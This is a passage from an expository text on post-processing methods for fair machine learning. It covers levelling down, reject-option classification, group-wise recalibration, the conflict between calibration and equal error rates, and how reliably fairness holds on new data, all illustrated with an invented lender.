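Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fair machine learning often closes gaps between groups by making the better-off group worse off, and that this is rarely justified. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first reclassify some black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary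 scans. If a gap remains when further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital can still close it by reclassifying white patients from high risk to low risk. More white patients then go without follow-up care, and no black patient benefits.

This happens because most methods search for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the equality. Changing the most uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain uncertain cases, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to raise one group and lower the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in standard examples from Fairlearn and from AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit. They also point out that researchers usually report only the size of the gap, which doesn't show whether anyone was made worse off.

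The equality requirement does not specify how high the common rates should be. Suppose the invented lender has only yes-or-no decisions and a default costs it 3.5 times as much as a lost good customer. Its original decisions cost 180 + 140 × 3.5 = 670. Moving both groups to (0.20, 0.60) costs 280 + 140 × 3.5 = 770, while refusing everybody costs 700. The linear program therefore refuses all 1,400 applicants, which satisfies equalised odds.

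A milder form of this has happened in Meta's ad delivery system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed the system to make the audiences for ads about opportunities, such as jobs, more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the imbalance that the settlement measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw these ads. The settlement likewise sets a target for differences between groups but no minimum for the total audience, although Meta's system does not flip decisions.

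Hardt and colleagues reply, as they do for equal opportunity, that the lender bears the losses from its poor information, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Under equalised odds this incentive is strong even when the poorly predicted group is small, because that group limits how well the lender can classify everyone.

Whether the lender bears the cost depends on the point at which the groups' rates are equalised. At (0.35, 0.80), A has as many approved repayers as before (400), and the lender bears the cost of 75 more bad loans in A and 30 more in B. At (0.20, 0.60), the main losers are the 100 repayers in A who are no longer approved. In the credit data, Hardt and colleagues found that equalised odds made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in all four groups. The incentive also has little effect on a lender that buys its scores, unless it can change vendors or add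 its own data.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be right in some circumstances. When a good is scarce and one group has had an unfair share, others can gain only if that group gives something up. Levelling down can also serve as a temporary protest, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that neither reason usually applies to a classifier. Detecting cancer in one patient does not prevent a hospital from detecting it in another, and people who fit these adjustments seldom give a reason for the losses.

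Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) formulates a similar minimum, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group that rules out levelling down. If the invented lender required a true positive rate of at least 0.80 in each group, it would leave A's threshold unchanged and lower B's to 0.4, which needs no randomness and leaves A's repayers no worse off.

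Under a minimum rate, B's defaulters still get loans more often than A's, so it does not replace equalised odds. If the lender also capped the false positive rate at 0.20, no adjustment of these scores would satisfy both limits for B. The lender would have to admit that its scores are not good enough for B, whereas under equalised odds it could hide the problem by making more mistakes about A.

On the Adult census records, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual way of reaching demographic parity, which lowers the men's rate. They plotted these results on the records used for fitting because new records would have made the curves noisier. A group that just meets its minimum on those records could therefore fall below it on new ones.

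## Reject-option classification: changing only the uncertain decisions

When a lender equalises error rates by flipping decisions at random, an applicant with a score of 0.95 can lose a loan to bad luck. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012) proposed changing only the decisions the model is least sure of, with no random draw. Their method, reject-option classification, has four steps, where p is a person's score:

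1. Compute the confidence of each decision, max(p, 1 − p). It is 0.5 at a score of 0.5 and approaches 1 as the score nears 0 or 1.
2. Choose a number θ between 0.5 and 1, and put everyone whose confidence is below θ into a "critical region".
3. Inside the region, approve every member of the disadvantaged group and refuse every member of the advantaged group.
4. Outside the region, keep the original decisions.

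The name comes from classifiers that abstain, or "reject" a case, when they are too unsure. Suppose abstaining is 1 − θ times as bad as making a mistake. The classifier's chance of being wrong is 1 − max(p, 1 − p), so it should abstain when its confidence, max(p, 1 − p), is below θ. The fair version discards the model's prediction in the same cases but still gives everyone a decision.

In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) explain why borderline decisions are the ones to change. They suppose that a biased decision-maker first judges merit, then adds or subtracts a little for the person's group. A university that marks women down slightly will still admit the outstanding ones, so the bias changes only close decisions. A model trained on those decisions learns the bias, so its narrow refusals of women and narrow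 approvals of men are the most suspect. This reasoning suits records of human judgments, such as admissions or hiring, but it suits the invented lender less well because the lender's records show who repaid rather than how a loan officer judged them.

Reversing the least confident decisions also reduces expected accuracy the least for a given number of reversals. Reversing a decision that has confidence c raises the expected number of mistakes from 1 − c to c, an increase of 2c − 1. This increase is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.9 at 0.95.

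### Two thresholds tied together

If each person has one score, the procedure amounts to a threshold of θ for the advantaged group and 1 − θ for the disadvantaged group. These thresholds move the same distance in opposite directions, so the lender learns only one number instead of a separate threshold for each group.

With θ = 0.6, the invented lender's threshold becomes 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The lender now refuses 150 people in A it used to approve, and approves 70 people in B it used to refuse. The middle row of the table assumes that applicants are spread evenly between the old and new thresholds.

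| θ | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | True positive rates, A / B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no change) | 400 of 500 | 120 of 200 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 320 |
| 0.55 | 350 of 500 | 140 of 200 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 340 |
| 0.60 | 300 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 0.60 / 0.80 | 360 |

At θ = 0.6, the gap of 0.20 in A's favour becomes a gap of 0.20 in B's favour. At θ = 0.55 the gap closes, but the lender makes 340 mistakes, compared with 310 when it lowers B's threshold to 0.4 and leaves A's unchanged. The rule always causes some levelling down, because any θ that helps B also raises A's threshold. Here 50 repayers in A lose their loans and 20 in B gain one.

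Moving both thresholds equally far seldom closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi's formula for demographic parity, for example, moves B's threshold further than A's because B is smaller. The accuracy argument for reject-option classification doesn't account for this because it is based on how many decisions change, not how much of the gap those changes close.

Kamiran and colleagues also express θ as a ratio of costs, θ/(1 − θ), which is 1.5 when θ is 0.6. In group B, the lender acts as if refusing a repayer were 1.5 times as bad as approving a defaulter, and in group A it does the reverse. A lender might defend the weighting for B as a remedy for past exclusion. The weighting for A is harder to justify, because a default in A costs the lender no more than a default in B.

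### Searching for θ

To find θ, the lender starts at 0.5 and raises it until the gap closes on a set of validation records. Each increase can only lower A's true positive rate and raise B's, so the difference moves in one direction and the search is simple. The resulting θ depends on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the invented lender would stop at about 0.53, where both groups have a 45% approval rate but their true positive rates still differ by 0.08.

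The toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) adds a second parameter. Its code tries 100 values of a central threshold t and, for each, 50 values of a margin m. It approves members of the advantaged group who score above t + m and members of the disadvantaged group who score above t − m. By default, it keeps the combinations that bring the two groups' approval rates within 0.05 of each other. Of these, it picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of actual negatives refused.

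The second parameter removes the tie between the thresholds. With t = 0.45 and m = 0.05, the lender gets thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the cheaper solution that θ alone could not reach. t and m can produce almost any pair of thresholds, as long as the disadvantaged group's threshold is not the higher one. The software therefore fits two numbers, as many as it would if it set each group's threshold separately. It can also change decisions that were not uncertain. If t is 0.2 and m is 0.1, it reverses refusals of people in B who score between 0.1 and 0.2, even though the model was fairly sure about them.

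If no combination meets the bounds, the code issues a warning and chooses the combination with the lowest value of the fairness measure rather than the one nearest zero. The measure is negative when the disadvantaged group does worse. When every value is negative, the code therefore selects the combination with the largest gap against that group, and users who ignore the warning would end up using it.

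### Disagreement among several models

A second version of the method needs no scores. It trains several models, has each vote yes or no, and uses the majority's share of the votes as the confidence. With five models and θ = 0.6, a 3–2 split falls in the critical region and a 4–1 split does not. If θ is just below 1, any disagreement puts a case in the critical region. Kamiran and colleagues compare the models to an admissions committee, where biased members can sway the result only when the others are divided over an applicant.

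The user can also fix θ and control the gap by choosing the models. The more often the models disagree, the more decisions the method changes. On *Communities and Crime*, a set of American community records, a naive Bayes model and a nearest-neighbour model disagreed on about 37% of cases, and using this pair eliminated the gap.

A lender that receives only yes-or-no decisions could use this version if it bought them from several vendors, but it would have only coarse control over how many decisions to change. With three vendors, the only possible splits are 3–0 and 2–1, so the lender could change either all the 2–1 cases or none of them, unless it was also willing to overrule unanimous votes.

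Kamiran and colleagues later added a check on individual cases. For each woman in the critical region, for example, the program finds the men most similar to her and gives her the decision that most of them received. They argue that this would be more convincing in court because it resembles the paired comparisons that lawyers use to prove discrimination. Accuracy was similar, but the run on the Adult census records took 55 seconds instead of 14.

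### Experimental results

Kamiran and colleagues compared their methods with earlier ones on three datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each model on records left out of its training. The table gives the best accuracy that the new methods and the earlier ones each achieved with a 5-percentage-point gap in positive decisions.

| Dataset | Records | Gap in the data | Reject-option methods | Earlier methods |
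|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime (race) | 1,994 | 43.1 points | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census, 2001 (sex) | 15,150 | 29.9 points | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Adult (sex) | 16,281 | 19.5 points | 84.8% | 84.5% |

Only the first difference is large, and it comes from the smallest dataset. The other two are small enough that picking the best of several variants and base models after seeing the results could explain them.

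Kamiran and colleagues also tested whether the method corrects biased records. They trained models on the 1971 Dutch census and tested them on the 2001 census, in which the gap between men and women was less than half as large. As θ rose from 0.5, accuracy increased until the gap in predictions had fallen to about 20 points. This result fits their account, but they would also have seen it if women's economic position had improved between the two censuses, whether or not the 1971 records reflected biased decisions.

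Kamiran and colleagues also claim that raising θ first removes the part of a gap that legitimate factors, such as working hours, cannot explain. On the Dutch data, they reduced that part to nearly zero, while earlier methods left up to about 10 points. But the basic rule does not use working hours to choose which decisions to change. If a user raises θ until the total gap disappears, women will do better than men who work the same hours.

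Later comparisons mostly use AIF360's code and so test the version with two parameters. Lohia and colleagues ran it on six tasks from three datasets, using 25 random splits of each. In five of the six tasks, it came closest to equal approval rates, ahead of random flipping for equalised odds and their own method. They also measured how many people would get a different decision if their record listed the other group and nothing else changed. Reject-option classification sometimes increased that number, as expected, since group membership alone settles every decision in the critical region. On the Adult dataset, it reduced the number more than the other methods did, but lost balanced accuracy.

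*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) compared 12 methods on credit data, with applicants under 25 as the disadvantaged group. On 1,000 German credit records, reject-option classification reduced the approval gap from 0.256 to 0.040 and balanced accuracy only from 0.712 to 0.711, but estimated profit fell by about a quarter. A lender should therefore choose thresholds based on its own costs rather than on balanced accuracy.

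On 21,568 loans from a Romanian bank, the method reduced the approval gap from 0.591 to 0.010 and the gap in true positive rates from 0.574 to 0.030. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.776 to 0.714. But the gap in false positive rates reversed. Moldovan's averages imply that young defaulters went from being approved about 22 percentage points less often than older ones to about 28 points more often. The data contain only around 200 young defaulters, so the exact size of this reversal is uncertain.

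Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested eight methods on four datasets with three types of base model and 20 random seeds. They focused mainly on models trained on synthetic records, which were generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Reject-option classification and equalised-odds flipping usually gave the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Both were tuned on real held-out data, which may help explain why they worked well with models trained on synthetic records.

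### Sorting many groups into two classes

The method requires someone to classify every group as either disadvantaged or advantaged. Suppose the lender has a third group whose true positive rate is 0.70, between B's 0.60 and A's 0.80. The lender must give that group either B's lower threshold or A's higher one, and cannot leave its threshold unchanged. Merging groups can also hide gaps between them. A merged true positive rate of 0.80 may be the average of 0.90 in one group and 0.70 in another with the same number of repayers.

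Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, examined three ways to combine two attributes, such as age and sex, into one yes-or-no label. A person counts as disadvantaged if they have at least one of the two disadvantages (OR), both (AND) or exactly one (XOR). Under OR, a young woman gets the same treatment as an older woman or a young man, even if she faces more discrimination than either. AND ignores people with only one disadvantage, and XOR puts people with both into the advantaged class.

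In 50 simulations of 5,000 people each, OR barely reduced the accuracy of reject-option classification, while XOR reduced it by about 12% and AND by nearly 25%. This is probably partly because AND put three quarters of the people into the advantaged class. The method refuses borderline members of that class, although most people in the simulation repay. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed, so tuning θ separately for each rule might have reduced the losses.

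Treating the wrong group as disadvantaged can widen the gap that the method is meant to reduce. *Fairness Theatre* tested six adjustments on student records from a Canadian college, and two of them favoured groups that were already ahead because the researchers had defined disadvantage by group size.

### When the confidence is wrong

The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* warns that poorly calibrated scores put the critical region in the wrong place, and that the method cannot correct bias in confident predictions. *Fairness Theatre* notes that the method changes little for groups with few borderline cases. A wider region affects more people, but only by overriding confident predictions.

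Some miscalibration does no harm. If a model's scores are too extreme by the same amount in both directions and in both groups, so that true chances of 0.4 and 0.6 appear as 0.2 and 0.8, the lender can set θ = 0.8 and change the same decisions that θ = 0.6 would change with calibrated scores. Miscalibration causes problems when scores are too low or too high on average, or are wrong in different ways for different groups.

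The invented lender has this problem, because its scores are too low both for the people in B between 0.4 and 0.5 and for the 150 people in A between 0.5 and 0.6. Of those 150, 100 repay (67%), so refusing them adds a net 50 mistakes. If the lender first replaced each band's scores with its actual repayment rate, these people in A would have a confidence of 0.67 and lie outside a critical region with θ = 0.6. Those in B would score 0.57 and pass the ordinary threshold of 0.5. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 0.80, and the lender would not need a critical region.

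## Recalibrating scores group by group

Recalibration fits a function that turns old scores into new ones that match observed outcomes. A simple form replaces the scores in each band with that band's actual repayment rate. Fitting a separate function for each group is a fairness adjustment, because a given score then means the same chance of repayment in every group.

### What miscalibration does to decisions

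Suppose that 60% of people in group A with a score of 0.6 repay their loans, compared with 70% in group B. The lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $186 on a default, so it breaks even at a 65% chance of repayment and approves only people who score at least 0.65. Refusing everyone who scores 0.6 saves it about $14 per applicant in A but forgoes about $14 per applicant in B. The people it refuses in B are also more likely to repay than the members of A it approves at 0.65. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes decisions based on such scores as systematically less justified for one group.

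At a threshold of 0.5, the same miscalibration would not change the decisions for these applicants, since 0.6 and 0.7 are both above it. Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between a person's score and the true rate for people with that score. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method of choosing decisions that aims at *predictive parity*, meaning that the share of approved people who turn out positive is the same in every group. It shows that if no score is off by more than ε, that share differs between groups by at most 2ε under this method. An error of 0.10 could thus cause a gap of up to 0.20, though the gaps in the paper's tests were considerably smaller.

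### Four ways to correct a score

The two simplest methods work on the log-odds of a score s, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), and then convert the result back to a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Method | New score | Numbers learned per group |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 |
| Histogram binning | Share of positives in the score's bin | 1 per bin |
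| Isotonic regression | Step function that never decreases | As many as the data call for |

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced temperature scaling for this purpose. The method moves all scores towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1. Raising B's 0.6 to 0.7 requires a T of 0.48, which also lowers 0.4 to 0.3. A score of 0.5 never changes and no other score crosses it, so temperature scaling cannot change any decision at a threshold of 0.5. It also cannot correct a group's scores when they are all too low.

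Platt scaling can in effect lower a group's approval threshold. With a = 1 and b = 0.44, it multiplies the odds of everyone in B by 1.56, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.70 and 0.4 becomes 0.51. If the lender then approves everyone at 0.5 or above, B's threshold on the old scores is 0.39.

Both methods above assume that the error follows a particular curve, while histogram binning only assumes that people in the same bin are alike. Of the 70 people in B who scored between 0.4 and 0.5, 40 repaid, so all 70 get a new score of 0.57. Isotonic regression also sets where the bins begin and end. It fits the step function closest to the outcomes, provided that a higher old score never leads to a lower new one.

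### Which corrections overfit in a small group

Group B has 400 records. If the lender divides them into ten equal bins, each bin holds 40 people, and a repayment rate near one half has a standard error of 0.08, so the rates of neighbouring bins can easily come out in the wrong order. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the number of records needed for binning to reach a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins. It proposes fitting a smooth curve first and then averaging the curve's values within each bin, which needs far fewer records when there are many bins.

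Isotonic regression never reverses the order of the scores, but it can closely fit chance patterns in the data. If the three highest-scoring people in group B's records all repaid, it gives every later applicant with a score that high a 100% chance of repaying. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) therefore recommends Platt scaling, which has two parameters, when data are scarce.

A method can also be too rigid. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that when a model is trained after dropping many records of the more common outcome, Platt scaling cannot properly calibrate even a perfect model if its input is the predicted probability. Using log-odds as the input avoids the problem, because dropping those records multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which the intercept b can undo.

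The largest comparison so far supports using log-odds. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. On yes-or-no tasks, the three best methods on average, including Platt scaling, all fitted logistic curves to log-odds. On the largest set of such tasks, Platt scaling on raw probabilities and the binning methods made predictions worse. No method consistently beat the uncorrected models there, so a lender should check that recalibration helps before adopting it. These tests corrected whole populations. Correcting each group separately leaves fewer records for each fit, which should favour simple curves even more.

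However, the number of parameters is only a rough guide to overfitting. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling to many classes, on a network that sorted pictures into 100 classes. Matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 pictures, and it raised the calibration error from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered the error to 1.3%. But Berta and colleagues found that a version of matrix scaling with just as many parameters was the best method for tasks with more than two classes. This version penalizes large parameter values, with the penalty adapted to the number of records and classes. They conclude that suitable penalties distinguish the best methods better than parameter counts do.

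A correction can also go out of date. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that a score calibrated at one base rate becomes wrong when the base rate changes, and a change in only one group opens a gap between groups. Suppose B's base rate falls from 50% to 40% in a recession, while repayers and defaulters each keep the same spread of scores. At each score, the odds of repaying in B fall by a third, so a score that used to mean a 60% chance of repaying now means 50%.

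### Measured calibration error is too high in small groups

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts people into bins by score. It averages the absolute difference between each bin's mean score and its share of positives, giving larger bins more weight. Chance alone makes these differences nonzero, and because their absolute values are averaged, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

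Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, the expected measured error in a bin is about 0.8σ, where σ is the standard error of the bin's repayment rate. For the 70 people in B who scored between 0.4 and 0.5, that is 0.047. For a bin of 150 people in A, it would be 0.032. B's scores would therefore look about 1.5 times as badly calibrated as A's even if both were perfect.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, used records of 40,830 heart-attack patients to show that measured calibration error is larger in smaller samples. They fitted one model of 30-day mortality and measured its average calibration error on samples of different sizes. The error averaged 0.0130 with 500 patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of 0.0120 with 500 patients.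 Their best correction shrinks the whole error curve until chance would explain the difference between the shrunken error and the measured error. It reduced the figure for 500 patients to 0.0067. They warn that uncorrected comparisons between groups confuse small group size with poor calibration.

The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of method. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) chose between temperature scaling, binning and isotonic regression for ten neural networks. They identified the best method for three networks using the usual measure, and for seven using a measure that adapts the number of bins to the data. They also advise using bins with equal numbers of people rather than equal widths.

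Berta and colleagues also point out that giving everybody the base rate produces almost perfect calibration but makes the scores useless. They therefore rank methods by how much each improves the Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score gets worse when a correction discards information.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

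Recalibrating each group does not make error rates equal, and usually cannot. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* with a short argument about average scores. For a group with base rate r, let x be the average score of its actual negatives and y the average score of its actual positives.

1. Among people with score s, a share s are positive, so under calibration the average score of the whole group is r.
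2. That average is also (1 − r)x + ry.
3. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × r/(1 − r).

If two groups have the same x and the same y, and y is below 1, then r/(1 − r) is also the same in both, so their base rates are equal. The only other possibility is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

For example, if repayers average 0.70 in both groups, defaulters average 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50% but only 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 30%. The invented lender doesn't have this problem because half of each group repay. But equal base rates don't guarantee equal averages, so repayers in A could still get higher scores on average than repayers in B.

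Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV be the share of positive decisions that are correct. For every correct positive decision there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Counting both in a group with base rate r gives

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless every positive decision is correct or nobody receives a positive decision.

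This explains much of the argument over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both races. Both claims were accurate. In Chouldechova's sample, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

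Small departures from calibration do not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if all the conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem does not specify how near, so a lender can learn little from it about what a tolerance of, say, 0.05 would permit.

Despite this conflict, a lender can keep its scores calibrated and also equalise the error rates of its decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies when a calibrated score can lead to equal error rates if the decision-maker ignores group membership. A positive decision is then more reliable in one group than in another. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* instead equalises base rates by changing the stakes for each group so that people in both behave similarly. The same decision may then carry a larger penalty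 or reward in one group, which many people would also consider unfair.

### Calibrated equalised odds

Pleiss and colleagues found that if the scores must stay calibrated, equalised odds has to be relaxed to equality between groups on a single error cost. They define the generalised false positive rate as the average score of actual negatives, and the generalised false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among actual positives. The user chooses either rate, or a weighted sum of the two, as the cost to equalise.

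The method leaves the worse-served group's scores alone. In the better-served group, it picks a random share α of people and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. These people are a random sample of their group, so the base rate is a calibrated score for them. The right share is

α = (cost in worse-served group − cost in better-served group) / (cost of giving everyone in the better-served group its base rate − cost in better-served group).

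Suppose the lender has recalibrated its scores, and repayers then average 0.74 in A and 0.62 in B. The generalised false negative rate is one minus that average, so it is 0.26 in A and 0.38 in B. If everyone in A were given the base rate of 0.50 as a score, A's false negative rate would be 0.50. So α = (0.38 − 0.26)/(0.50 − 0.26) = 0.12/0.24 = 0.5, and half of A's applicants get a score of 0.50 regardless of their records. This raises A's false negative rate to 0.38, halfway between 0.26 and 0.50 and equal to B's.

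The lender estimates only α and a base rate, but from limited records. If its estimate of B's cost is off by 0.02, α is off by 0.08, and 8% of A's applicants wrongly lose or keep their scores.

When base rates differ, closing one gap between groups can open another. Suppose B's base rate were 40% and its cost still 0.38. B's defaulters would then have an average score of 0.25, close to the 0.26 for A's defaulters before the adjustment. The adjustment closes the gap between repayers but raises the average for A's defaulters to 0.38, which opens a gap of 0.13 between defaulters. Pleiss and colleagues prove that calibrated scores cannot equalise two different costs across groups when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect.

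The method also equalises average scores rather than decisions. At a threshold of 0.50, the lender approves everyone in A whose score it withheld, and A's true and false positive rates rise from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.90 and 0.60. At a slightly higher threshold, the lender refuses them all, and the rates fall to 0.40 and 0.10. A lender that applies a fixed threshold should therefore calculate the error rates of its decisions before using this method.

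Pleiss and colleagues tested it on three datasets:

| Task | Groups | Cost to equalise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Women and men | False negatives | Possible, but with more errors overall and a wider gap in false positives |
| Heart disease, 906 adults | Middle-aged people and seniors | False negatives, weighted three times as heavily as false positives | Possible with little change |
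| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | False positives | Impossible |

The heart data needed little adjustment because the groups' costs were already almost equal. On COMPAS, even giving every white defendant the group's base rate as a score would not have raised their cost to that of black defendants. Ordinary equalised-odds flipping matched the error rates on COMPAS, but the scores were no longer calibrated.

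Pleiss and colleagues criticize their own method for equalizing groups by making predictions worse for one of them, and for leaving to chance which members of that group bear the loss. Spreading the loss more evenly might address the second problem but not the first, since no calibrated solution has fewer errors unless the underlying model improves. They think most practitioners would reject withholding information at random in health care or criminal justice. They suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates in many cases, and collecting more data or better features for the worse-served group.

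The method is nevertheless available in the toolkit AIF360. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) found no description in the toolkit's online documentation of how the method works or whether it guarantees fairness. A user could therefore easily withhold half of a group's scores without knowing it.

### Is calibration enough?

People who defend calibration as the main standard of fairness argue that it makes equal scores mean equal risk. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) traces this idea to educational testing in the 1960s, and defenders of COMPAS relied on it in the dispute with ProPublica.

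But *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* also shows that models with low prediction error are often calibrated by group without any special effort, so a lender may find that it has nothing to correct. For the same reason, calibration is weak evidence that anyone has dealt with unfairness.

A lender can also treat a group very poorly while using calibrated scores. If the lender gave all 400 people in B a score of 0.50, their scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 200 of them would repay. With a threshold of 0.55, it would refuse all of them, including those 200. Requiring the lender to use the most accurate scores available, as Corbett-Davies and Goel do, would prevent it from deliberately discarding information, but wouldn't require it to collect useful information about B that it never had.

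For credit scoring, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues cite a recommendation to prefer equal error rates over calibration, because calibration permits unequal ones. They still include Platt scaling by group among the fairness adjustments they test. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) rejects any general ranking of the two criteria. It argues that violating either one is unfair in some cases but not in others, so an example from criminal justice cannot settle what a lender should do.

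How much calibration matters depends partly on who uses the score. A miscalibrated score will mislead a judge or loan officer who reads it as a probability. If software compares the score with a threshold and nobody else sees it, only the resulting decisions affect the applicants, and calibration matters mainly as a way of making those decisions well. Calibrating scores by sex does not ensure that they are calibrated by age, or among older women, so some methods calibrate scores over many overlapping groups at once.

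## How few parameters are learned, and what that guarantees on new data

The adjustments described so far learn very few numbers from data. The table counts them for K groups.

| Adjustment | Numbers learned | With 2 groups | With 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | K | 2 | 10 |
| Flip probabilities | 2K | 4 | 20 |
| Randomised thresholds | Up to 3K | 6 | 30 |
| Reject-option classification | 1 | 1 | 1 |
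| Platt scaling by group | 2K | 4 | 20 |
| Histogram binning by group, ten bins | 10K | 20 | 100 |

A randomised threshold takes three numbers per group: two thresholds and the probability of using the lower one. The version of reject-option classification in AI Fairness 360 fits two numbers instead of one. The fairness requirement can reduce the count, because once the lender chooses a common true positive rate, that rate determines every group's threshold. The method in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) searches for only one number when there are two groups, however complex the base model is.

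In-processing refits the model itself. Even a small neural network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 10,689 parameters, and training can adjust all of them to satisfy a fairness constraint on the training records.

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside on the basis of a similar count, of eight quantities. But such a count does not reflect how many records the lender has for each estimate.

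### Why a threshold can fit little noise

Fitting a rule means choosing, from many candidates, one that looks good on the records. Each candidate's measured rate differs from its true rate by chance, so with enough candidates, some will look fair by luck. If a cell holds m records and there are M candidates, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured rate is within √(ln(2M/δ)/(2m)) of its true rate.

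Group B has 200 repayers. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.10 for a single rule chosen in advance and 0.21 for one chosen from a million candidates. If each parameter of the small network is a 32-bit number, there are so many possible networks that the lender would need about 12 million repayers from group B to lower the bound to 0.10. Real networks usually do far better than this crude count suggests, although Laakom and colleagues found that networks' fairness gaps grew on new data.

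There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the same count would seem to promise nothing. But thresholds on one score are ordered. Lowering a threshold slightly adds a few people and removes nobody, so neighbouring thresholds have almost the same rates and nearly the same luck. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured rate is within

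√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

of the true rate at every threshold at once. This is the bound for a single rule chosen in advance, so the lender can look at its records before choosing a threshold and keep the same guarantee. It holds for any base model and any distribution of scores, including scores with ties. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.06 for a cell of 500 records and 0.30 for a cell of 20.

A gap involves two cells, so the lender has to add two bounds and split δ between them. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 equalizes the true positive rates in the lender's records. With 200 repayers in B and 500 in A, the lender can be 95% confident that the true gap is at most 0.17. This is a weak guarantee, since the original gap was 0.20. The likely error is much smaller, because the bound has to cover the worst case. By the usual normal approximation, the true gap would be below about 0.07 in 95% of samples of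 this size.

Randomising adds parameters but doesn't loosen the bound. If a group uses two thresholds, its rate is a weighted average of the rates at each, so its error cannot exceed the larger of the two errors. Flipping decisions can reduce the error. If the lender keeps approvals with probability p and approves refused applicants with probability q, any error in the measured rate is multiplied by p − q. For group A, moved to (0.20, 0.60) with p = 0.733 and q = 0.067, the error shrinks by a third.

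Recalibration is different because the lender wants the new scores themselves to be accurate. With ten bins of 40 records each in group B, the lender can be 95% confident only that all ten estimated repayment rates are within 0.27 of the true rates. But if the correction never reverses the order of the scores, as with isotonic regression, any threshold on the new scores is also a threshold on the old ones. The error rates of the decisions then have the same guarantee as before, even if the new scores are poorly calibrated. The number of records in each cell or bin therefore matters more than the number of parameters learned.

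### Constrained training followed by a correction

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, compared what training and post-processing can each guarantee for equalised odds. They analysed a procedure with two steps:

1. Use half of the records to train the most accurate model whose fairness gap on those records is below a small tolerance.
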